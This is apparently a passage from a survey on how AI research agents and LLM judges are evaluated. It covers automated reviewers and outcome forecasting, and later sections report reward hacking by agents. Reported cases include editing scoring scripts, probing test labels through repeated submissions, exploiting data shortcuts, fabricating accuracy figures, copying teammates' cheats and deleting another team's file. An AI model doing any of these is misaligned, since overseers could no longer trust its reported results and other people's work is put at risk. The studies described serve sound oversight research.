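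| Trained outcome predictor | A description of the experiment, sometimes with code or earlier results | The result |
| Measured task score | Performance on held-out data | Whether the method is new, and why it works |

*MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, includes a rubric that its LLM judge uses to score a paper's novelty on a ten-point scale. A 5 or 6 means that the contributions are "somewhat incremental", while a 9 or 10 means that they are novel and likely to have a lasting impact. The top scores therefore combine a comparison with earlier work and a forecast of the paper's impact.

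A judge that reads only the paper can't tell whether the results are real. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that eight of ten MLR-Bench projects by one coding agent contained unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data. MLR-Bench's judge therefore also reads the execution records.

Pairwise comparison makes the judge choose between two ideas that it might otherwise give the same score. Comparing every pair among 1,000 ideas would take 499,500 comparisons, so some systems use a Swiss tournament, a chess format in which each round pairs entries with similar records. Ten rounds take only 5,000 comparisons. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the idea generator that Chenglei Si and colleagues released in 2024 drafted 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament. LLM judges can favour an answer because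 of its position or length. Showing the judge each pair in both orders corrects for position but not for length.

Measured task scores involve the least guesswork about performance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight machine learning problems. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate model, the same in every run, writes the code. After up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, the final submission is scored on test data that the model has never seen. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less computing time; the expert used 2.3 times as much (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

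That score does not measure novelty. Another model sorted 540 of the submissions by originality and found none whose main component was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published components. None of the human experts' submissions had a new main component either.

Someone also has to supply a scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 had to build its own tests, and its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, but most research questions are closer to tasks without a supplied scoring method.

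### The AI Scientist and its automated reviewer

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, is the best-known system that relies on a simulated review panel. It first appeared in *The AI Scientist* (2024). *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in Nature in March 2026, describes the original design, which starts from a program that people supply, and a later version that writes its own. Both go through four stages:

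1. *Ideas.* A language model builds up an archive of hypotheses with experimental plans. It searches the literature and drops ideas that closely resemble published work. In the version with supplied code, it also rates its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
2. *Experiments.* The version with supplied code runs up to five experiments and makes up to four attempts to repair each one that crashes. The other version explores many variants in parallel, first to get a working program, then to tune its settings, run the main experiments and carry out ablations. After each of these steps, an LLM chooses the most promising variant as the starting point for the next.
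3. *Paper.* The system fills in a conference template from its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite.
4. *Review.* The Automated Reviewer scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection.

The Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It writes five separate reviews, then acts as the area chair, who weighs the reviews and makes a decision.

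To validate it, the team compared its decisions with the real ones on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. The model might have seen the papers from 2017 to 2024 in training, but the 2025 papers came after its training data ended. The human figures come from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
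|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A coin flip would score 0.5. The team concludes that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as human reviewers, and by this measure it does, but the two make opposite kinds of mistakes. Human reviewers turned down about half of the papers that another committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected.

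When a pipeline produces mostly weak papers, accepting bad ones is a worse error than rejecting good ones. If 100 of 1,000 papers deserved acceptance, the Automated Reviewer, at its 2025 error rates, would accept 83 of those and 468 of the other 900. Only 15% of the accepted papers would deserve it, compared with 24% at the human error rates. The team acknowledges that this comparison is inexact because the two sets of rates come from different conferences.

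The team also used the Automated Reviewer to track progress. Papers scored higher when The AI Scientist ran on newer models or conducted more experiments, and the team infers that future versions will be much better. The scores show that the papers became more convincing to an LLM, but the reviewer reads only the finished paper and cannot check it against the code. When Meng and colleagues compared papers from the second version of the system with their code, most of the papers described a different method from the one in the code.

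### The workshop test

Sakana's team also had human reviewers score three generated papers, which it submitted, with the organisers' permission, to an ICLR 2025 workshop on ideas that had not worked as expected. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the top-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any AI-generated paper.

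The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. With a 70% chance each, at least one of the three papers would have succeeded 97% of the time. One success in three is below the workshop's average, but three ordinary papers would do no better about 22% of the time. The result shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but it is weak evidence of how often it does so.

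The team also selected the submissions by hand, picking promising outputs at each stage and checking that the ideas suited the workshop, the code ran and implemented them correctly, and the formatting was right. It did not edit the text or the code. The team argues that without this selection the pipeline would still have produced the same papers, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is true, but an automated pipeline would also have to find those papers, and checking whether code implements an idea is among the hardest parts of the job.

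*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* calls the accepted paper a milestone and expects rapid improvement. But the team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, and they list naive ideas, wrong implementations and inaccurate citations among the common faults.

Critics object mainly to the evaluation. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, say that work on AI scientists relies on automatic judges and sometimes on "cherry-picked" submissions to peer review. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, argue that such open-ended projects lack a reliable baseline for objectively measuring whether the proposed method is an improvement. Both objections hold for the workshop test, where reviewers judged the quality of a paper, not whether its method outperformed an existing one.

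### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Two studies by Si and colleagues show that expert judgement of untested ideas also has problems. The first, in 2024, compared human and AI ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal. Two more sets of 49 came from an AI generator, one selected by its automatic ranking and the other by a person. The team rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and experts rated them without knowing their origin. They rated the AI ideas as more novel, with no significant difference in feasibility. The comparison somewhat favoured the generator, because its proposals were selected from thousands of drafts.

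In the second study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it. They could change experimental details but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of ten before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

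| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. The AI ideas went from ahead to behind on every measure after the experiments, but this reversal is less certain than the larger fall. The final differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score are statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but not if each project does. Counting by project is sounder, because several reviewers read the same project.

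Random assignment rules out the team having picked AI ideas whose ratings were high by chance. A difference in the quality of the work is also an unlikely cause, since reviewers found both groups equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. The written reviews suggest another reason. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or was expensive to run.

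Six of the AI ideas included human evaluations that the researchers could not carry out, so they used automatic ones instead. When Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores.

Individual ideas' scores before and after testing were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas. Expert ratings of untested proposals therefore predicted the later scores poorly in this study. The later scores are also opinions, though better informed ones. The ideas came from a 2024 Claude model and covered only prompting methods, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current systems.

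Later studies have moved toward running the ideas automatically. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) shows that the result can depend on which model writes the code. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for a reinforcement learning task, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented them. For training a small language model, the figures were 90% and 78%. A low score for an idea may therefore reflect a coding failure.

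*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes a newer generator, CAR, whose ideas LLM judges rated as less feasible than those of The AI Scientist v2. When the same agent implemented both systems' ideas on two sets of machine learning tasks, CAR won 75.0% and 64.8% of its comparisons with other methods, against 56.2% and 53.7% for The AI Scientist v2. The judges rated different CAR ideas from the ones the agent implemented, so the study doesn't show that a low feasibility rating is wrong for a given idea. Researchers would have to rate and test the same ideas to find out, as Si and colleagues did.

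### A correlation of −0.06 between novelty and performance

MLRC-Bench compares ratings with measured performance on the same solutions. Agents worked on seven problems from machine learning competitions, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data, and each solution's effectiveness was its performance on a hidden test set. OpenAI's o1 model then explained the idea behind each solution and rated it from 1 to 5 for innovativeness and four other qualities. The correlation between innovativeness and effectiveness was −0.06, the near-zero figure mentioned earlier. Leaving the code out of o1's prompt made little difference.

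Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a low correlation between novelty ratings and effectiveness does not show that the ratings are inaccurate, because effectiveness is not a measure of novelty. Suppose a judge correctly labels two methods as novel and two as familiar, and one method of each kind works. The correlation between novelty and effectiveness is then zero, even though every label is correct.

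Any real relationship between ratings and results would also have been hard to detect on this benchmark, because nearly every solution performed badly. The best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human solution, and many scores were close to zero or negative. Agents also failed to fix most of the errors they met while running code, so a good new idea could score low because its code was broken. The negative correlation that Jiang found between judged novelty and later impact is hard to interpret for similar reasons.

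Choosing the methods that an LLM calls innovative is no better than choosing at random if the goal is good performance on tasks like these. More worryingly, the LLM judge often gave favourable ratings to solutions that performed worse than the baseline.

### Predicting the result before the experiment

An evaluator can forecast an experiment's result instead of rating novelty or excitement. The practical advantage is that the experiment can prove the forecast wrong.

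*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could search for papers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on past outcomes. They took 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, removed the results from the descriptions and kept 869 pairs for testing. The trained model chose the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5.

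Before training, the small model scored at most 30%, although random guessing between two ideas should score 50%. The test probably counts unusable or inconsistent answers as errors, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form. A pipeline also has to recognise the many ideas that fail, but these are scarce in leaderboard data, which consists mostly of methods that someone thought worth publishing.

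*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* tested newer models on ideas written by AI. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to programs for eight prediction tasks. Half were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, so that the outcomes would vary. Five models then saw the current code and score, the idea and the code change, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning they shared about half of their variation with the actual changes.

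If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve, the idea with the highest prediction will on average bring $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the gain that the best idea would bring over an average one. For Opus 5.5 this is $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$. If the best idea in a batch would add 2 points more than the average idea, the model's first choice would add about 1.4 more, which makes the predictions useful for deciding what to run first. However, the $R^2$ of 0.49 comes from a set that deliberately included harmful changes. If every idea in a batch is an attempt at improvement, the differences are likely to be smaller and harder to predict.

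Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes, so a pipeline that ran only ideas with a large predicted gain could miss some of the best ones. The choice of coder mattered less than in the earlier execution study. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 of the ideas gave nearly the same result.

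Even a perfect forecaster would make errors, because identical experiments give slightly different results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this unavoidable error by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. They then asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and expressed the average error relative to the usual change between experiments in a run. Using the run's last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.608, while a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

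Models that predict research results need to be compared with simple baselines. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict the output of machine learning programs, and the model outperformed much larger prompted models on 1,700 new programs. But statistics about each task already predicted many of the final scores. The trained model had a clearer advantage in predicting why a program would crash, because the cause can depend on a single line of code.

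Forecasts are less accurate outside machine learning. In *SciPredict* (2026), leading models correctly predicted 14 to 26% of experimental outcomes in the natural sciences, and human experts about 20%. The experts were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models could not tell which of their own predictions were reliable, so a pipeline couldn't use their confidence to decide which experiments to skip.

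### When generator and judge make the same mistakes

Suppose a language model has learned that label smoothing always helps with noisy labels. It may propose smoothing for data with very heavy noise, where Wei and colleagues found that the advantage disappears. If the same model then judges the proposal, it is likely to approve it because of the same mistaken belief. Its error rate on other people's bad ideas would then underestimate its error rate on its own.

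Adding a second judge helps only to the extent that its errors are different. Take two judges that each pass 20% of bad ideas. If their errors are independent, both pass $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of the bad ideas. If they make exactly the same errors, both pass 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. In general, when each judge passes a share $p$ of bad ideas, the share that both pass is

$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p),$$

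where $\phi$ is the correlation between their verdicts on bad ideas. With $p = 0.2$, this is $0.04 + 0.16\phi$. Among 900 bad ideas, 36 would pass both judges at a correlation of zero, 108 at 0.5 and 180 at 1.

Averaging scores has the same limit. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) averages the ratings of three judges from different companies. If the errors of three equally accurate judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the typical error by about 18%, compared with 42% if the errors are independent. Even an unlimited number of such judges would reduce it by only 29%. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews all come from one model, so combining them reduces random variation but not the model's consistent errors.

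To measure $\phi$, researchers need ideas that have already failed in careful experiments. Suppose each of two judges passes 40 of 200 such ideas, and 24 of the ideas (12%) pass both. Then $\phi = (0.12 - 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5$. The calculation has to exclude good ideas, because two competent judges will agree on many of them for the right reasons. A high correlation doesn't prove that shared training is the cause, since some bad ideas would fool anyone. Having human experts judge the same 200 ideas would help separate the two explanations.

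The same approach works for a generator and a judge. Several models each propose ideas, every model judges all the ideas, and experiments show which ones fail. If a judge passes 35% of its own bad ideas but 20% of equally bad ones from other models, the difference is evidence of shared errors or of self-preference, a tendency to favour its own work.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* used a design of this kind and found no self-preference. After correcting for each forecaster's general optimism and for the quality of the ideas, models overrated their own ideas by only 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is an average, so two models could still overrate the same bad ideas even if neither favors its own ideas overall.

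Models seem to favor their own output more when they judge quality in general. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) introduced a set of regular tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and graded models by the standards the group applies to its staff. The tasks include planning research projects. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for staff on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

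A pipeline that let such a model choose between its own draft and a better human one would tend to keep the worse draft. The finding doesn't show whether the models favour their own style or miss the same weaknesses when judging that they missed when writing. Asking them to judge another model's work with the same weaknesses would help distinguish these explanations.

An agent's claims about its own research deserve similar caution. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain, and Owen and Bye warn that AI "will claim otherwise".

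### What human calibration adds

Researchers can calibrate a judge by having experts score a sample of the same ideas and comparing the two sets of scores. If experts approve only 30% of the ideas that the judge rates 8 out of 10, the pipeline can treat an 8 as a 30% chance of approval. This corrects scores that are too generous, but it cannot improve a ranking that is no better than random. The sample must also include ideas that the judge rejected, because otherwise nobody will learn how many good ones it discards.

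*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that LLM reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. An LLM reviewer that agrees with experts on soundness may therefore still disagree with them on novelty, so each quality needs to be calibrated separately.

Agreement on averages can also hide errors on individual ideas. The survey by Zhang and colleagues reports this problem for long scientific answers. A judge might rank three generators in the same order as experts do because its random errors cancel out over 100 ideas from each. It could still be unreliable when a pipeline uses it to choose which two of one generator's 100 ideas to test.

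A judge meant to predict results is better calibrated on ideas with measured results, including some it predicted would fail. Expert opinions of untested ideas aren't enough, because the judge would also reproduce the experts' mistakes. The ratings in Si and colleagues' first study, for example, would have trained it to give higher scores to AI ideas whose advantage disappeared once people carried them out.

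## How research agents game their scores

A measured score involves less guesswork than a judge's opinion, but an agent can raise it without doing the research. This is called reward hacking, which means exploiting how a test measures success instead of doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that such an agent often optimises its objective exactly as the designers wrote it. In those cases, the fault is a mismatch between what the designers wrote and what they wanted.

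### Three routes to an undeserved score

Suppose an agent has to find a training method that makes an image classifier more accurate when some training labels are wrong. A script compares the classifier's predictions for hidden test pictures with the correct labels and returns the accuracy.

The agent could interfere with the measurement, for instance by changing the scoring script to report the best of ten runs instead of their average. It could do this without being told to cheat. An agent debugging its own program reads the files around it, and if it can edit the scoring script, it has another way to raise its score.

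A program can also score well without any change to the script by using a shortcut in the data that bypasses the research question. If all the ship pictures came from one website and had an unusual file size, a program could recognise ships by file size. Ordinary training can produce this result, because a learning algorithm uses any pattern that predicts the label. The program would identify ships accurately, but its accuracy would not show how well it copes with wrong labels.

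An agent can raise its score by resubmitting the same method, because results vary randomly between runs. If identical training runs vary in accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 100 runs will be about 1.25 points above their average. Trying several versions is normal research practice, and all 100 scores are genuine, but it is a mistake to treat the highest as the method's accuracy.

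*AI Finds A Way* sorts reward hacks by what has to change to stop them. Some are valid under the scoring rules, so the designers have to change what they reward. Others depend on a bug or a missing restriction in the environment, which the designers can fix. File sizes and lucky runs are the first kind and the edited script is the second, though the distinction isn't always clear.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

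*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of these problems in automated research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. This problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

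The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to read two replies to a chat message and predict which one people preferred. The student learned from the teacher's answers, many of which were wrong, and the goal was for it to end up better than the teacher.

The metric is performance gap recovered (PGR):

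$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on test data, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. In an invented example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, so the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of those points, which gives a PGR of 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. If a student does worse than its teacher, its PGR is negative.

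Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours, and the computing and model calls cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones, so 0.23 is not the most that two people could achieve in a week. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 is therefore probably luck, because methods that scored well by chance were more likely to be kept.

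Most of the gain in performance gap recovered (PGR) probably doesn't come from gaming, because several of the methods make sense as answers to the research question. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.93, adjusts the student until its verdicts are confident and stay the same when the two replies swap places. This needs no correct labels. Another, which reached 0.75, trains only on the half of the examples where the teacher's label best fits how the strong model groups similar texts. The methods also grew more complex early in the search and then levelled off while PGR kept rising, so they were not simply piling up tricks.

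### What different starting directions did

Each of the nine agents started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions. Those agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, they finished with almost triple the researchers' score, which would be a little under 0.7.

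Wen and colleagues measured the narrowing by having Claude sort the ideas into eleven families and computing the entropy across the agents at each point. The entropy collapsed quickly without the suggestions but not with them. The agents in a team read one another's findings, so each team counts as a single observation, and the study had only one team per condition. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, though its direction agrees with the other evidence on parallel generators.

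More detailed guidance made things worse in earlier trials, where Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out. The pool was itself skewed toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, after the agents had committed to them. An agent with only a vague direction could drop an idea after a small test. These trials were informal, and Wen and colleagues did not repeat them at full scale.

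### The agents' reward hacks

The study's other two tasks were judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and judging whether code was correct. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove exploitable patterns from all three tasks, but the agents still found so many ways to game the mathematics and coding tasks that the team used only the chat task for the main search.

The experiment was meant to measure how much a strong student model can learn from a weak teacher model. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer. On coding, an agent ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. Both methods are sensible ways to check a solution and would suit a user who only wanted correct verdicts, but neither involves any learning from the teacher.

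The agent found another coding shortcut because the team had collected solutions from several language models to avoid favouring one model's style. It learned to group the solutions by the model that had written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct code.

Other hacks used the scoring server. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. With the invented gap of 20 points, the 1.25 points gained by luck from picking the best of 100 runs would add about 0.06 to PGR. If the gap were only 5 points, they would add 0.25. Agents also compared the scores of nearly identical submissions to recover the correct labels of the five test examples they were least sure of. This combines two of the routes, because the agents submitted repeatedly to find hidden answers rather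 than to get a lucky score.

Limiting submissions suppressed these hacks only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully, but the same hacks appeared. Moderate limits also do little to reduce the score inflation that comes from selecting the best of many runs. The best of 1,000 equally good runs is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is still 2.5 above it, so a tenfold cut removes less than a quarter of the inflation.

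Nobody on the team had predicted any of the hacks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Anthropic detected the mathematics and coding shortcuts and disqualified those entries. Entries that scored well partly because of a lucky random seed are harder to disqualify, because their methods may still be good.

### Why poor transfer is a different fault

The team then applied two of the methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings but not add or remove parts. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the researchers' baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already judge without training, which was much less for code.

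Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, starting from the strong model's own preferences, and retrains on the corrected labels. It raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the range of noise. They found that the large model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that their simple way of asking for those preferences was the cause. This method had scored 0.78 on the small models. They did not test the method that had reached 0.97, so the trial gives little evidence about how it would perform.

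A method can fail to transfer even when the agent didn't cheat to get the original score. For example, label smoothing can improve accuracy at moderate noise but lose its advantage at heavy noise. The right response in such cases is to narrow the claim to the conditions where the method works. If the agent did cheat, the original score is not evidence for the claim even under the original conditions.

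A method can transfer well and still exploit patterns in the data instead of addressing the research question. On mathematics and coding, methods that did this also scored well on the harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside to test generalisation. That would be expected if, for example, the most common answer is usually right for competition problems too. Tests on new data can catch methods that fail to transfer, but someone has to read a method to judge whether it addresses the research question.

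### How often agents cheat at research

Anthropic's study shows how agents can game a score when they have days to work and a single number to raise, but it does not measure how often they do so. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a rate for research tasks. Seventeen models each attempted 38 tasks once, with instructions that gave a pass mark to reach and did not mention cheating. They cheated in 105 of the 646 sessions (16%), and every model cheated on at least three tasks.

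Models cheated in 30.5% of sessions on what the paper calls research-pipeline tasks and in 2.9% of sessions on the others, a difference the average hides. In the 51 sessions where the researchers could date the cheating, the first sign came a median of 71% of the way through, so a short trial run could easily miss it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning event logs, training a small model on them and reporting its accuracy. Every job could be solved honestly, but the working folders also contained ways to cheat that real evaluations often leave open, such as a readable answer file. Thaman recorded cheating separately from success, so a run could be both correct and dishonest. Each job also had a harder version that offered the same ways to cheat but took more work to solve honestly. The table gives the share of runs with an exploit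 for five of the models.

| Model | Standard version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions of the tasks. Successful honest runs needed a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones, and Thaman attributes the rise in cheating to shortcuts becoming more attractive as the honest route gets longer. Sonnet 4.5's rise was too small to be statistically significant. Even so, a model that never cheats on easy tasks may cheat on research, where the honest route is even longer.

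Whether an agent can check its own results also affects how often it cheats. When Thaman linked steps into chains, cheating rose sharply at chains of five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data or limits, so it is the first whose result the agent cannot verify itself, as is the case for much of research.

The two DeepSeek models share the same architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. The large difference between them suggests that training on rewards teaches models to look for whatever earns the reward. But all of their later training differed, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

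Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, usually about efficiency. One agent that made up its accuracy figures described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". These justifications may not reflect what drove the choice, but they are consistent with cheating that starts as ordinary problem-solving. When Thaman closed most of the loopholes, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models succeeded about as often as before.

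All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the benchmark scores each attempt once, so it doesn't measure resubmission at all.

### General and task-specific exploits

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates exploits that work on almost any research task from those that depend on how a particular task measures success.

| Scope | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| General | Makes up results |
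| General | Changes the code that computes the score |
| General | Uses held-out data for training or for choosing a model |
| General | Leaves unfavourable results out of the average |
| General | Replaces the required data or model with an easier one |
| Task-specific | Fits its predictions to a known property of the test set, such as equal numbers in each class |
| Task-specific | Returns empty output quickly when the score counts only speed |

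A reviewer can look for general exploits without knowing the field, because they break rules that hold in any laboratory, but identifying task-specific exploits requires a judgement about the task. Li and colleagues cite a contest to train a small language model to a target score as fast as possible, in which some agents stopped training as soon as they reached the target. The evaluation group METR needed the contest's maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from real improvements.

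HackBench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built from this list, tests whether a model can find the cheating in a record of an agent's work. It contains 169 records from 13 machine learning tasks, one of them based on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem. In 41 records the agent cheated of its own accord. Li and colleagues made the other 128 by having a model insert an exploit into an honest record and alter the later output to match. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the exploit.

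The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the exploiting commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were actual exploits. Six of the eight models did considerably worse. Because every record contains an exploit, these figures do not show how often a model would flag an agent that had not cheated. HackBench also does not show how often agents cheat, because its builders selected or created every case.

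### Instructions and other agents

Li and colleagues inserted exploits partly because agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it. Such instructions worked less well in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Looking up a published solution, for example, counted as cheating. Increasingly strict warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest warning, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a warning.

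Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed.

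Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the example they saw. The habit also carried over to new problems where agents could not see teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

In Anthropic's study, nine agents shared a forum and their code. Sharing helps good methods spread, but it could also spread shortcuts. Wen and colleagues do not report whether any of the hacks passed from one agent to another.

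### Cheating rates in December 2026

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker's cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores for several models and some details of the method.

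| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but differences between neighbouring ranks mean little. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes the score of Fable 5.2, from the same company, and nearly reaches those of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. Models from one company can also differ widely, as Google's do.

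Gray Swan also counts behavior other than score gaming. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is careless or harmful, but it doesn't make a false hypothesis look true. A low rate of misbehavior on such tasks also doesn't guarantee a low rate in a research loop that runs for days, because cheating in the other studies became more common when honest work took a long time and was hard to check.

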